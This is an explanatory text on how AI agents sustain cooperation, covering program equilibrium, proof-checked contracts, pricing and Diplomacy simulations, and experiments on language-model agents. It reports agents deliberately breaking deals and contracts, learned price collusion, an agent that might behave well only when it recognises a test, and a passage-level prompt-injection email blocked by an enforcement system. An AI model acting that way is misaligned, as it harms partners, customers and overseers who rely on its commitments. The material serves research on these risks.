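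Alder used its own promise to cancel Birch's and then bought Birch's cooperation cheaply. It could do the same to any other promise Birch might make, so the efficient outcome is never stable in this game.

Requiring both agents to accept a single contract solves the problem, because neither can then change the terms alone. Suppose the contract requires any agent that defects to pay the other 2, and takes effect only if both sign it. Cooperating then yields 2 whatever the other agent does, while defecting yields 1.5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Cooperation is therefore dominant once both have signed. An agent that refuses to sign plays the original game and gets 1, so both should sign.

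Alder and Birch may still disagree about the terms. Alder could propose the same contract with an extra fee of 0.9 from Birch, which would leave Alder with 2.9 and Birch with 1.1. Birch should accept if its only alternative is a payoff of 1. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent learned to propose such contracts and took nearly all the gains from cooperation. They expect deployed agents to compete to be the one that proposes the terms.

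Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a proof that mediators and contracts can each sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. The theorem also covers repetition and reputation, but when Tewolde and colleagues tested all four mechanisms, language models cooperated more with contracts and mediators.

Promises that refer to each other need more care. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. If Alder and Birch each commit to copying the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their commitments, and nothing determines which will happen.

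### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents can get around this circularity if each can read the other's code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players that submit programs to move for them. Suppose Alder and Birch both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If Birch submits anything else, Alder's program defects and Birch gets at most 1 instead of 2. Neither company can gain by changing its program, even though they play only once.

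With more players, the program also contains a punishment for each player that might submit a different program. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can sustain any outcome of the players' independent choices that gives each of them at least its minimax payoff. This result is close to the folk theorem for repeated games, but it applies to games played only once.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist notes that a single extra space in one program would make two such programs defect against each other. So would rewriting one program's rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", even though the meaning is the same. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls that in an early tournament, many programs searched their opponent's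 code for particular words, and the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's move. If Alder and Birch both use it, Alder's program simulates Birch's, which simulates Alder's, and so on. Each level has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program cooperates, and every program above it copies that move.

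If Birch submits a program that always defects, Alder's program cooperates only 5% of the time, so Birch averages 1.1 instead of 2. Copying deters defection here as long as each simulation has at least a 50% chance of leading to another. The threshold for δ under grim trigger is the same, because the nested simulations work like the rounds of a repeated game.

In another approach, a program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If a proof that both cooperate existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a statement with this property is provable, so the proof exists. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022)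 shows that such a program also cooperates with one that uses simulation, so two companies could cooperate without first agreeing on which method to use.

Simulation becomes harder with three agents. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never end. If each program instead simulates only one of the others, chosen at random, it can detect a defection but not the reason for it. For example, when Alder's program simulates Birch's and the result is defection, it cannot determine whether Birch's program defected first or was punishing Cedar's.

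In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so they run fewer levels, and those at the bottom move without simulating any others. These programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than its minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation without shared random numbers cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's fragile programs can.

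### Checking a neural network

A language-model agent's program includes its weights, prompt, memory, tools and the code that connects them. Before Alder relies on reading or running Birch's agent, it needs evidence that Birch will use these same files for the real decision and cannot change them or overrule the agent afterwards. A simulation also has to look real to the simulated agent, which might otherwise cooperate only when it recognises a test. Even then, a language model's output is usually partly random, so one simulated run shows only what the agent might do.

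Proving how an agent will behave is harder. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. It is easier to prove that a particular network produced a particular output. According to Sun and colleagues, cryptographic methods could do this in 2023 for a network the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, but they made the network take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Another option is remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware certifies what software the computer is running. Both methods can establish which program acted, but not whether it will cooperate.

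### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that checks each action before it happens and requires the agent to prove that the action complies with the contract, so there is no need to predict what the agent will do. In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa.

1. **Clauses.** The two sides sign a contract in a formal language. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the designated consulate, and it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The two sides also choose an AI model and a prompt that will rate the hotels from photos and reviews.
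2. **Escrow.** A program called the Airlock takes custody of the passport and of the agency's €300 fee. Both sides first use remote attestation to check what software the Airlock is running. The agency's agent works inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools, such as one for booking hotels.
3. **A proof for each action.** Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a proof that the clauses will hold throughout the action, whatever happens. The Airlock generates the statement that the agent has to prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.
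4. **The checker.** A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, nothing happens and the agent receives an error message.
5. **Settlement.** Once the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and a visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or if 30 days pass first, the Airlock refunds the €300.

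Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent that first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The booking fails because the agent has no rating to use in a proof. It requests one and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock blocks that too. No valid proof exists for booking the Belvedere or sending the passport, so the Airlock can block both without recognising the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as an attack.

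The agent is otherwise free to plan. With €1,100 left after the first booking, it could spend €700 on one of the remaining nights and €400 on the other, but it could not prove that a €1,200 booking stays within the budget. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy.

The paper proves that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The Airlock begins to pay the agency only if the agent has achieved the goal, and it begins either payment or termination by the deadline. These guarantees depend on seven assumptions about everything other than the agent.

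| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent exceed the budget |
| The description of each tool covers everything it can do | A booking triggers a fee that the description omits |
| The contract starts with every clause satisfied, and the Airlock's automatic steps keep it that way | The Airlock starts the refund too late to meet the deadline |
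| The Airlock runs as designed | Its host changes an action after the check |
| The records match the world | The Airlock records a booking that the hotel never made |
| The clauses cover what the parties want | The visa and the hotel bookings are for different dates |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent copies the passport and sends it by another route |

The family's trip is also not guaranteed, because an honest agent that cannot find a proof in time cannot act. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often this would happen or how much harm it would do.

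The construction covers one agent under one contract, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper. That case matters most for the three purchasing agents. A contract could require Birch's agent to report every supplier it uses, but the Airlock could enforce this only if all of Birch's purchases went through it. If Birch placed a few orders with the best supplier by telephone, its agent could comply with every clause and still leave that supplier out of its report.

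### Gaps in the contract and attacks on the enforcer

That gap is a general problem, since no contract covers everything its parties care about. Binding enforcement can make it worse, because a capable agent will look for actions that the clauses permit but the parties would not want. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to search for such cases before anyone signs. For example, the agents could show the family a trip that satisfies every clause but is useless. When a contract relies on an AI model's judgement, a hotel could also write its description to win a high rating from that model.

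Every device also relies on an enforcer. The holder of a deposit could keep it, and a mediator could favour one client. If companies won't show one another their agents' parameters, they may ask a mediator to vouch for the parameters instead. Sun and colleagues point out that the mediator could take bribes to misreport them without risk, because no single agent would have evidence of the cheating. Open software that both sides can inspect, like the Airlock's, reduces this problem, though both must still trust the hardware that certifies it.

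A blockchain replaces the single enforcer with many computers that all run the same smart contract, a program that holds and transfers money by fixed rules. But block producers still decide the order of transactions, and Sun and colleagues describe how they exploit this. If a producer sees that Alder's agent is about to pay up to 100 for a part on sale at 90, it can buy the part first and resell it to Alder for 100, a practice known as front-running.

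Auctions have a similar weakness. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If Alder bids 10 and Birch bids 6, Alder should pay 6, but an auctioneer that sees both bids can insert a false bid of 9.9 and charge Alder that instead.

Other attacks interfere with the information a contract receives, while the contract itself still runs as written. An agent can flood the network so that a rival's message arrives late, and a contract that treats silence as defection would then take the honest rival's deposit. An agent can also feed the contract false data. Where agents vote on which contract to adopt, one company could control the vote by using fake identities (a Sybil attack). Sun and colleagues consider this a greater danger among software agents than among people.

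### Threats and collusion

Commitment devices can enforce threats as well as promises. Tennenholtz's theorem covers unfair outcomes, such as the earlier one in which Birch averages 2.4 and Alder 1.2. Birch could submit a program that withholds its report 40% of the time if Alder's program always shares, and all of the time otherwise. If Birch commits to this program before Alder commits to anything, Alder's best response is to always share. Each company therefore has a reason to commit first. If both commit at once to incompatible demands, they may get 1 each and be unable to back down.

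The same devices could hold the purchasing agents to their price cap. Each agent could pay a deposit that it loses if it offers a supplier more than the agreed price. Most courts would refuse to enforce such an agreement, but a smart contract could enforce it without them. It would also remove an important weakness of cartels, which is that members need a long future together to keep one another in line. Secret prices would still weaken enforcement, as they do with other penalties.

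Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that binding commitments can support harmful coordination and make threats more credible. They suggest requiring extra approval or public disclosure for some contracts before the parties can use an Airlock. This requirement may be hard to impose because their design lets anyone host an Airlock.

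## Simulations and trained game-playing agents

The theory so far identifies strategies that could hold a coalition together, but it doesn't predict which ones agents will adopt. A simulation can help narrow this down. Its designer sets the payoffs and rules, lets many programs play, and sees which strategies emerge or survive. The results may change under different rules.

### Axelrod's tournaments

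The best-known early simulations are two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited researchers to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The first tournament had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random, and each match lasted 200 rounds. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. The designers of the 62 programs entered in the second tournament all knew what had won the first, and tit-for-tat won again.

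Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, but it won on total points because it did well with nearly every partner. Axelrod attributed this to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again, and follows a rule simple enough for a partner to work out. None of the eight best programs in the first tournament defected first.

Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common over time. One program spread at first by exploiting weak opponents, then died out after those opponents had disappeared.

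But the winner depended on the other entrants. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. In the second it came 24th, because some new entries exploited its leniency. In an anniversary tournament in 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. When two of them met, one then cooperated every time while the other defected, which raised the defector's score. The programs were in effect a coalition of Sybil identities, and they took the first three places.

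### Tit-for-tat after a mistake

Tit-for-tat performs poorly when there are errors. Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents both use it, and one week Alder's report gets lost. The next week, Birch's agent withholds its report, while Alder's agent shares because it received Birch's last one. The week after that, their roles reverse. The two keep taking turns defecting and average 1.5 a week instead of 2. A second error may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, the pair spend equal time in all four possible outcomes, which also averages 1.5, however rare the errors are.

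Some forgiveness solves most of the problem. If each agent ignores a third of its partner's defections at random, and 1% of moves go wrong, the average payoff rises to 1.97. An agent that always defects against such a partner gets only about 1.67, less than an agent that cooperates. If the agents forgave more than about half of all defections, always defecting would score higher than cooperating.

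Another remedy is win-stay lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff (2 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). After Alder's slip, both agents defect for one week and then return to cooperation. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) uses this strategy in its pricing algorithm and notes that the strategy punishes price cuts but, unlike grim trigger, can recover from a competitor's mistake. One week of mutual defection is too mild a punishment for the report-sharing game, though, because the defector loses no more than it gained by defecting.

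### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Researchers wrote the strategies in Axelrod's tournaments by hand. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let programs find their own. Two programs set prices for competing firms by Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program could choose from 15 prices and could see only the two prices from the previous period. It kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each of the 225 possible situations. After every period it updated one entry:

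new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

The weight on future profit, δ, was 0.95. At first the programs chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimated value. They couldn't send messages, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, their profits averaged 85% over 1,000 runs. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

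To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to lower its price for a single period. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47. The other program responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices step by step, usually returning to their original levels within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases, typically losing 3 to 4% of its long-run profit.

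The two pricing programs never learned grim trigger. Both kept trying random prices during training, so under grim trigger the first random price cut would have started a long price war. Only strategies that could resume cooperation after a price cut did well.

So a coalition can acquire an enforcement system without any agreement, and customers pay for it through higher prices. But it is now disputed whether the punishment keeps prices high. Some evidence suggests it does. Profits fell close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory, and so could not punish, or when they gave little weight to the future. A small forced price cut also led both programs to cut their prices further, which would be odd if they were only drifting back to their usual level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit of the punishment mechanism in such programs, describes a rival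 explanation by the economists Banchio and Mantegazza. Programs that learn side by side can make correlated errors in their estimates, and these errors can keep prices high without any punishment.

The cause of the high prices matters for regulators. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes to detect and dismantle the learned punishments, on the theory that high prices will not last without them. If correlated errors are the cause instead, removing the punishments would not lower prices.

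Calvano and colleagues presented their result as a proof of concept, partly because the learning was slow. In one setting the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. Language-model agents need no such training to set prices, and later experiments have also found lasting collusion among them.

### Making and breaking deals in Diplomacy

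The pricing programs could not make promises. Promises are central to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then all move at once. An attack often succeeds only with another player's support, so players with allies do better than those without. But the players are ultimately rivals, and the rules do not require them to keep their promises.

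In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues started with agents that already played well without communicating and gave them two ways to make deals for the next turn. In a peace deal, two agents promise not to attack each other. In a full deal, they specify what each of their units will do. An agent judges a possible deal by simulating the next turn and estimating each side's chance of winning. For full deals, it looks for the one with the highest product of the two sides' gains in that chance. A deal that adds 3 percentage points to each side's chance (a product of 9) beats one that adds 5 to one side's and 1 to the other's (a product of 5).

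When deals were binding, agents that negotiated full deals won up to 2.49 times as often as those that did not negotiate, and agents that negotiated peace deals won up to 1.56 times as often. Kramár and colleagues then made the deals non-binding and introduced "deviators", which accept deals but may break them. The simplest kind chooses its moves as if it had made no deal. A more sophisticated kind assumes that its partner will keep the deal, and breaks it whenever that seems to improve its own chances. Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their deals.

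In this setting, an agent can detect defection simply by comparing its partner's move with the deal, because each deal specifies which moves it allows and every player sees every move. The detection rate q is therefore 1 and the false alarm rate ε is 0. Only the victim responds to a defection, and it does so for the rest of the game.

Kramár and colleagues tested two responses. Some agents simply refused any further deals with the deviator. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. "Sanctioning agents" went further and tried to make the deviator lose, by choosing the move with the highest value of

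own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning.

When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

Agents that impose these sanctions reduce their own chance of winning. Suppose one move gives the victim a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another gives the victim 18% and the deviator 15%. A sanctioning victim picks the second move and gives up 2 percentage points. The other five players benefit from a weaker deviator without giving up anything, which puts them in the position of second-order free riders. Sanctioning agents lose nothing if nobody breaks a deal, but Kramár and colleagues found that their losses from sanctioning grow with the number of deviators. They also found that a population of sanctioning agents is not completely stable, because its members could gain by giving up sanctions or by breaking some deals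 themselves.

A deviator can also wait for a good moment to break a deal. Kramár and colleagues built one that keeps every deal until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tried many thresholds for both conditions, each in more than 40,000 games against six sanctioning agents. The most successful version kept 99.8% of its peace deals. When it did break one, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. Overall, it won just 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent. It won 53% of the games in which it broke a deal, but this is weak evidence of the value of betrayal, because the agent waited until its opponents were weak.

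Kramár and colleagues note that people who play Diplomacy also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. Sanctions that rely on future rounds fail when the victim has little power left to punish, and the game has no deposits that a player would forfeit for breaking a promise.

### Learning what the group punishes

The agents in the Diplomacy study began with a clear definition of a breach. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied agents that had to learn from one another what counted as misconduct. In one of their two games, 16 agents gather red, green and blue berries. Berries of each colour grow faster the more of that colour there are, so the group does best if everybody plants the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the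 other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent would prefer to leave it to the others.

Agents can punish one another with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. All agents see every punishment and every occasion on which an agent could have punished another but did not. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a small neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what another agent is doing. The agent gets a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would not.

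Groups with this design settled on a dominant colour more often than ordinary learning agents and earned more, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. In the berry game, the number of hits stayed about the same, so the improvement must have come from better targeting. In the second game, where agents have to clean up pollution, agents that could learn only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents but worse than agents with public records.

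The classifier reinforces whatever pattern appears first, good or bad. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, and punished agents that planted anything else. The study also avoids the second-order free-rider problem by rewarding agents for punishing. It shows how a group can agree on what to punish, but not whether self-interested agents would punish if doing so lowered their own reward.

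### Coalitions that charge for membership

A coalition can fund enforcement by taxing its members. In a model that Axelrod proposed in 1997, agents gather around leaders that guarantee cooperation inside the group and collect a tribute in return. Salazar, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2011), in *Emerging Cooperation on Complex Networks*, simulated a version with 1,000 agents that played prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours. Each leader makes its members cooperate with one another and defect against outsiders, and takes a percentage of their payoffs as a tax.

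Leaders initially took about 44% of their members' payoffs. In networks where every agent had about ten neighbours, many of them neighbours of one another, agents that left a coalition tended to rejoin the same one, so leaders had no reason to take a smaller share. About 60 coalitions survived, all defecting against each other, and members earned only about 20% of what they would have earned under full cooperation.

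Salazar and colleagues then let members decide how much tax they would tolerate and how likely they were to leave if the leader charged more. Agents copied these settings from others with higher payoffs. Nearly all agents ended up in one coalition with a tax of about 2.5%, and they earned about 93% of the maximum. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, the tax fell only to about 20%. The hubs usually became the leaders and faced less competition because there were few of them.

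When a leader taxes coalition members, their freedom to leave limits the tax only if they have somewhere better to go. Members cannot cheat in this model, because the leader chooses their moves. Peleteiro, Burguillo and colleagues removed the leader and its tax in *Fostering cooperation through dynamic coalition formation and partner switching* (2013). Their agents decided together how to treat members and outsiders, and could replace partners that had treated them badly. Combining coalitions with partner switching raised payoffs by up to 15% compared with either method alone, and by up to 30% compared with using neither.

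### Containing a hostile coalition

All of Salazar's coalitions defected against outsiders. Kretchmer and Crandall studied what outsiders can do about this in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, using a game for ten players. Each player starts with a popularity of 100 and gets a set of tokens every round. It can keep tokens to defend itself, give them to other players to raise their popularity, or use them to steal popularity. Tokens from popular players have more effect, so an early lead tends to grow.

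Two of the ten players form a hostile coalition. They keep all their tokens in the first round, which lets them recognise each other, much as the Southampton programs did. From then on they both attack the weakest outsider. If the other eight don't coordinate, the pair can eliminate them one by one.

Kretchmer and Crandall trained the other players over 200 generations of simulated evolution, in which the settings that led to the highest final popularity were passed on to later generations. They tested adding a measure of how threatening each group was (which they called fear), adding a chat channel, and varying the training partners. Agents trained with a random selection of others, with exact copies of themselves, or with an equal mix of the two. The table gives the average final popularity of agents without the fear measure.

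| Training partners | Chat | Against the hostile pair | With no hostile pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 81 | 123 |
| Random | Yes | 85 | 119 |
| Half copies | No | 136 | 240 |
| Half copies | Yes | 153 | 226 |
| All copies | No | 149 | 283 |
| All copies | Yes | 181 | 265 |

Training partners made the biggest difference. Agents trained with random partners defeated the hostile pair, reducing about 96% of its members to almost nothing. They did so by hoarding about 80% of their tokens, which kept them safe but poor. Agents trained with copies of themselves fought back and then resumed giving. A likely reason is that an agent that attacks the hostile pair takes the loss while everyone benefits. When all the defenders are copies, the benefit goes to agents with the same settings, so evolution favours settings that make agents contribute.

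Chat also helped against the hostile pair, but fear alone made no significant difference. Kretchmer and Crandall mention Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy in ordinary language, and cite a later analysis attributing its success more to strategy than to conversation.

Kretchmer and Crandall also had five agents trained with copies of themselves play alongside five designed to imitate human players. Without chat, the imitators finished with an average of 321 and the trained agents with 200. In some games, a few imitators cooperated until they were powerful and then eliminated the rest. The trained agents had learned to resist a coalition that attacks from the second round, but they often failed against allies that turned on them later.

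### Where the simulated games are too simple

The designers of all these games supplied the payoffs. The pricing programs received their exact profit after every period, and the Diplomacy agents could estimate how each deal would change their chance of winning. Alder's agent would first have to work out the loss caused by a missing supplier report, and may never be able to.

The agents also had few possible actions. A pricing program could choose among 15 prices, and the most successful deviator in Diplomacy considered only two features of its situation. A more flexible agent might find better times to defect. None of these agents could apologise, invent an excuse or persuade a third party that the victim was lying.

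Most importantly, breaches were easy to recognise in these games. Rivals' prices were public, Diplomacy deals specified the permitted moves, and agents in the berry game turned grey after eating, which marked likely free riders. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, collusion fell only moderately, from 85% to between 70% and 80% of the possible gain. But each program could still see exactly what its rival had charged, whereas Alder's agent cannot be sure whether a supplier missing from Birch's report is a breach.

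## Experiments: do language-model agents keep agreements and punish those who break them?

Researchers had to build a separate agent for each of the simulated games. A language-model agent can read the rules of a new game in plain English and start playing, so the same agent can play under several arrangements. Tewolde and colleagues used this to make the first direct comparison of ways to support cooperation, called CoopEval, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

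### Four mechanisms compared

CoopEval tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played one another in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the report-sharing game
- a public goods game for three players
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return
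- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5, both receive the lower price, and the player who named it takes a further $2 from the other

The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. When nothing supported cooperation, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated in about half of its decisions, though much less often in the public goods game.

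Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent moves. The fuller record described earlier also covered the partner's past partners. For mediators and contracts, every model drafted a proposal and the group voted. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

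The earlier theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists under all four mechanisms, but universal defection is still an equilibrium. The guarantee is weaker for the simpler reputation system and for the three-round records that the models saw. The experiment tests whether models reach the cooperative outcome.

The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully. The last column shows the result after better-scoring models have spread.

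| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own moves | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repeated partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The margins of error are wide, about 0.14 for repetition and 0.10 to 0.14 for reputation. The difference between the two reputation systems may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between reputation and contracts is too large for chance to explain.

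With contracts and mediators, one good draft is enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Players nearly always signed the winning contract, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It averaged 0.24 with mediators, compared with about 0.86 for Claude and both versions of Gemini.

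Contracts helped some models more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than a player gets from full cooperation, because a contract can move money from one player to another. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

### Why reputation did worst

Under reputation, defection began in the first round, when no agent had a record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners in 50% to 100% of first rounds. Because partners changed every round, a few early defectors can undermine cooperation with many partners.

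The models also defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Under the simpler system, they could not see whether that partner had been punishing a defector, which is the weakness of image scoring described earlier. They even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so agents had little reason to earn a good record.

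Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and act on it. A contract specifies the payoff for each move. With a mediator, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Under a reputation system, it has to infer a stranger's intentions from a list of past moves. When Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the models' written reasoning, it flagged uncertainty about other players in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

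Results from varying the settings in the prisoner's dilemma partly support this explanation. Under reputation, shorter records raised cooperation, as expected if the models struggled to interpret long ones. But cooperation also rose when further rounds were less likely, which should have weakened deterrence. Under repetition, changing δ from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference, which fits the theory because grim trigger needs a δ of only 0.5 to sustain cooperation with these payoffs.

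A ready-made score may be easier to use than a list of moves. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, showing each one a stranger's score, from −5 to 5, with a short history. The three reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, the gap was 37 points. The reasoning models also cooperated 12 points more often when told that future partners would see their choice.

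This comparison is only suggestive because the models and payoffs differ from CoopEval's. Tewolde also points out that the CoopEval agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging records. The low scores therefore apply only to these two reputation systems, and a better design might do well.

### When better-scoring models spread

The last column of the table comes from a simulated market in which all six models start with equal shares of users. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average gain users and the rest lose them.

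Without a mechanism, this process eliminates GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average payoff falls further. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average payoff rises almost to the level of full cooperation. A model that defects on a repeated partner loses that partner's cooperation, and a model that doesn't delegate to a mediator gains little from it. Unreliable models therefore earn less and become rarer, so the remaining models mostly meet one another.

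Agents that do well early can do badly later, as happened in Axelrod's simulation. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at first and the second-lowest at the end, probably because the partners it did well against had become rare.

Repetition gained the most, rising from 0.59 to 0.99, although it has no enforcer and no binding promises. Its weak initial result seems to come largely from mixing reliable and unreliable partners. However, the simulation only changes the shares of six fixed models, so no model learned to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents built to do so to future work. They could not run the simulation for reputation because partners change every round, so no model has a fixed payoff against any other.

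### Contracts that nobody enforces

In CoopEval, payments in a signed contract are made automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied contracts that are only promises. The three newer models it tested, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were told to maximise their own gain.

A customer and a caterer agree on deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup over 11 weeks. The customer pays in six of those weeks, and the caterer delivers in the five in between. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, stock spoils and part of an order may not arrive. The two sides cannot talk or renegotiate after signing, and no court or platform penalises a breach.

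To test how models carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them, the researchers wrote 180 contracts and paired each model with a program that kept the contract until the model broke it, then stopped paying or delivering. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first, and how many of these breaches were deliberate.

| Model | Broke first as customer | Deliberate | Broke first as caterer | Deliberate |
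|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once the caterer had delivered everything, which is the last-round defection that theory predicts. Sajja and colleagues do not count withheld final payments separately, but while its partner was still complying, the model kept the contract in 83% of its turns, which matches making five payments out of six. The model ended up with about 6% more than a program that always paid.

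Weaker models may not plan this far ahead. People who play a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds often cooperate at first and defect near the end, and they start defecting earlier as they gain experience. Jung and colleagues looked for this pattern in groups of five agents playing ten-round matches and did not always find it. Some agents defected early or switched back and forth, so the timing of an agent's first defection was weak evidence of whether it had foreseen the end.

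The figures for deliberate breaches come from another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which read each agent's reasoning at the time of the breach. On average, it judged 94% of customers' breaches deliberate but only 56% of caterers'. Most of Gemini's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash. An observer who saw only the missing pizzas could not have distinguished these failures from defection. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped. The classification is preliminary, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

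When ingredients and prices varied, the models broke contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to keep them as when they had a 55% chance, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches.

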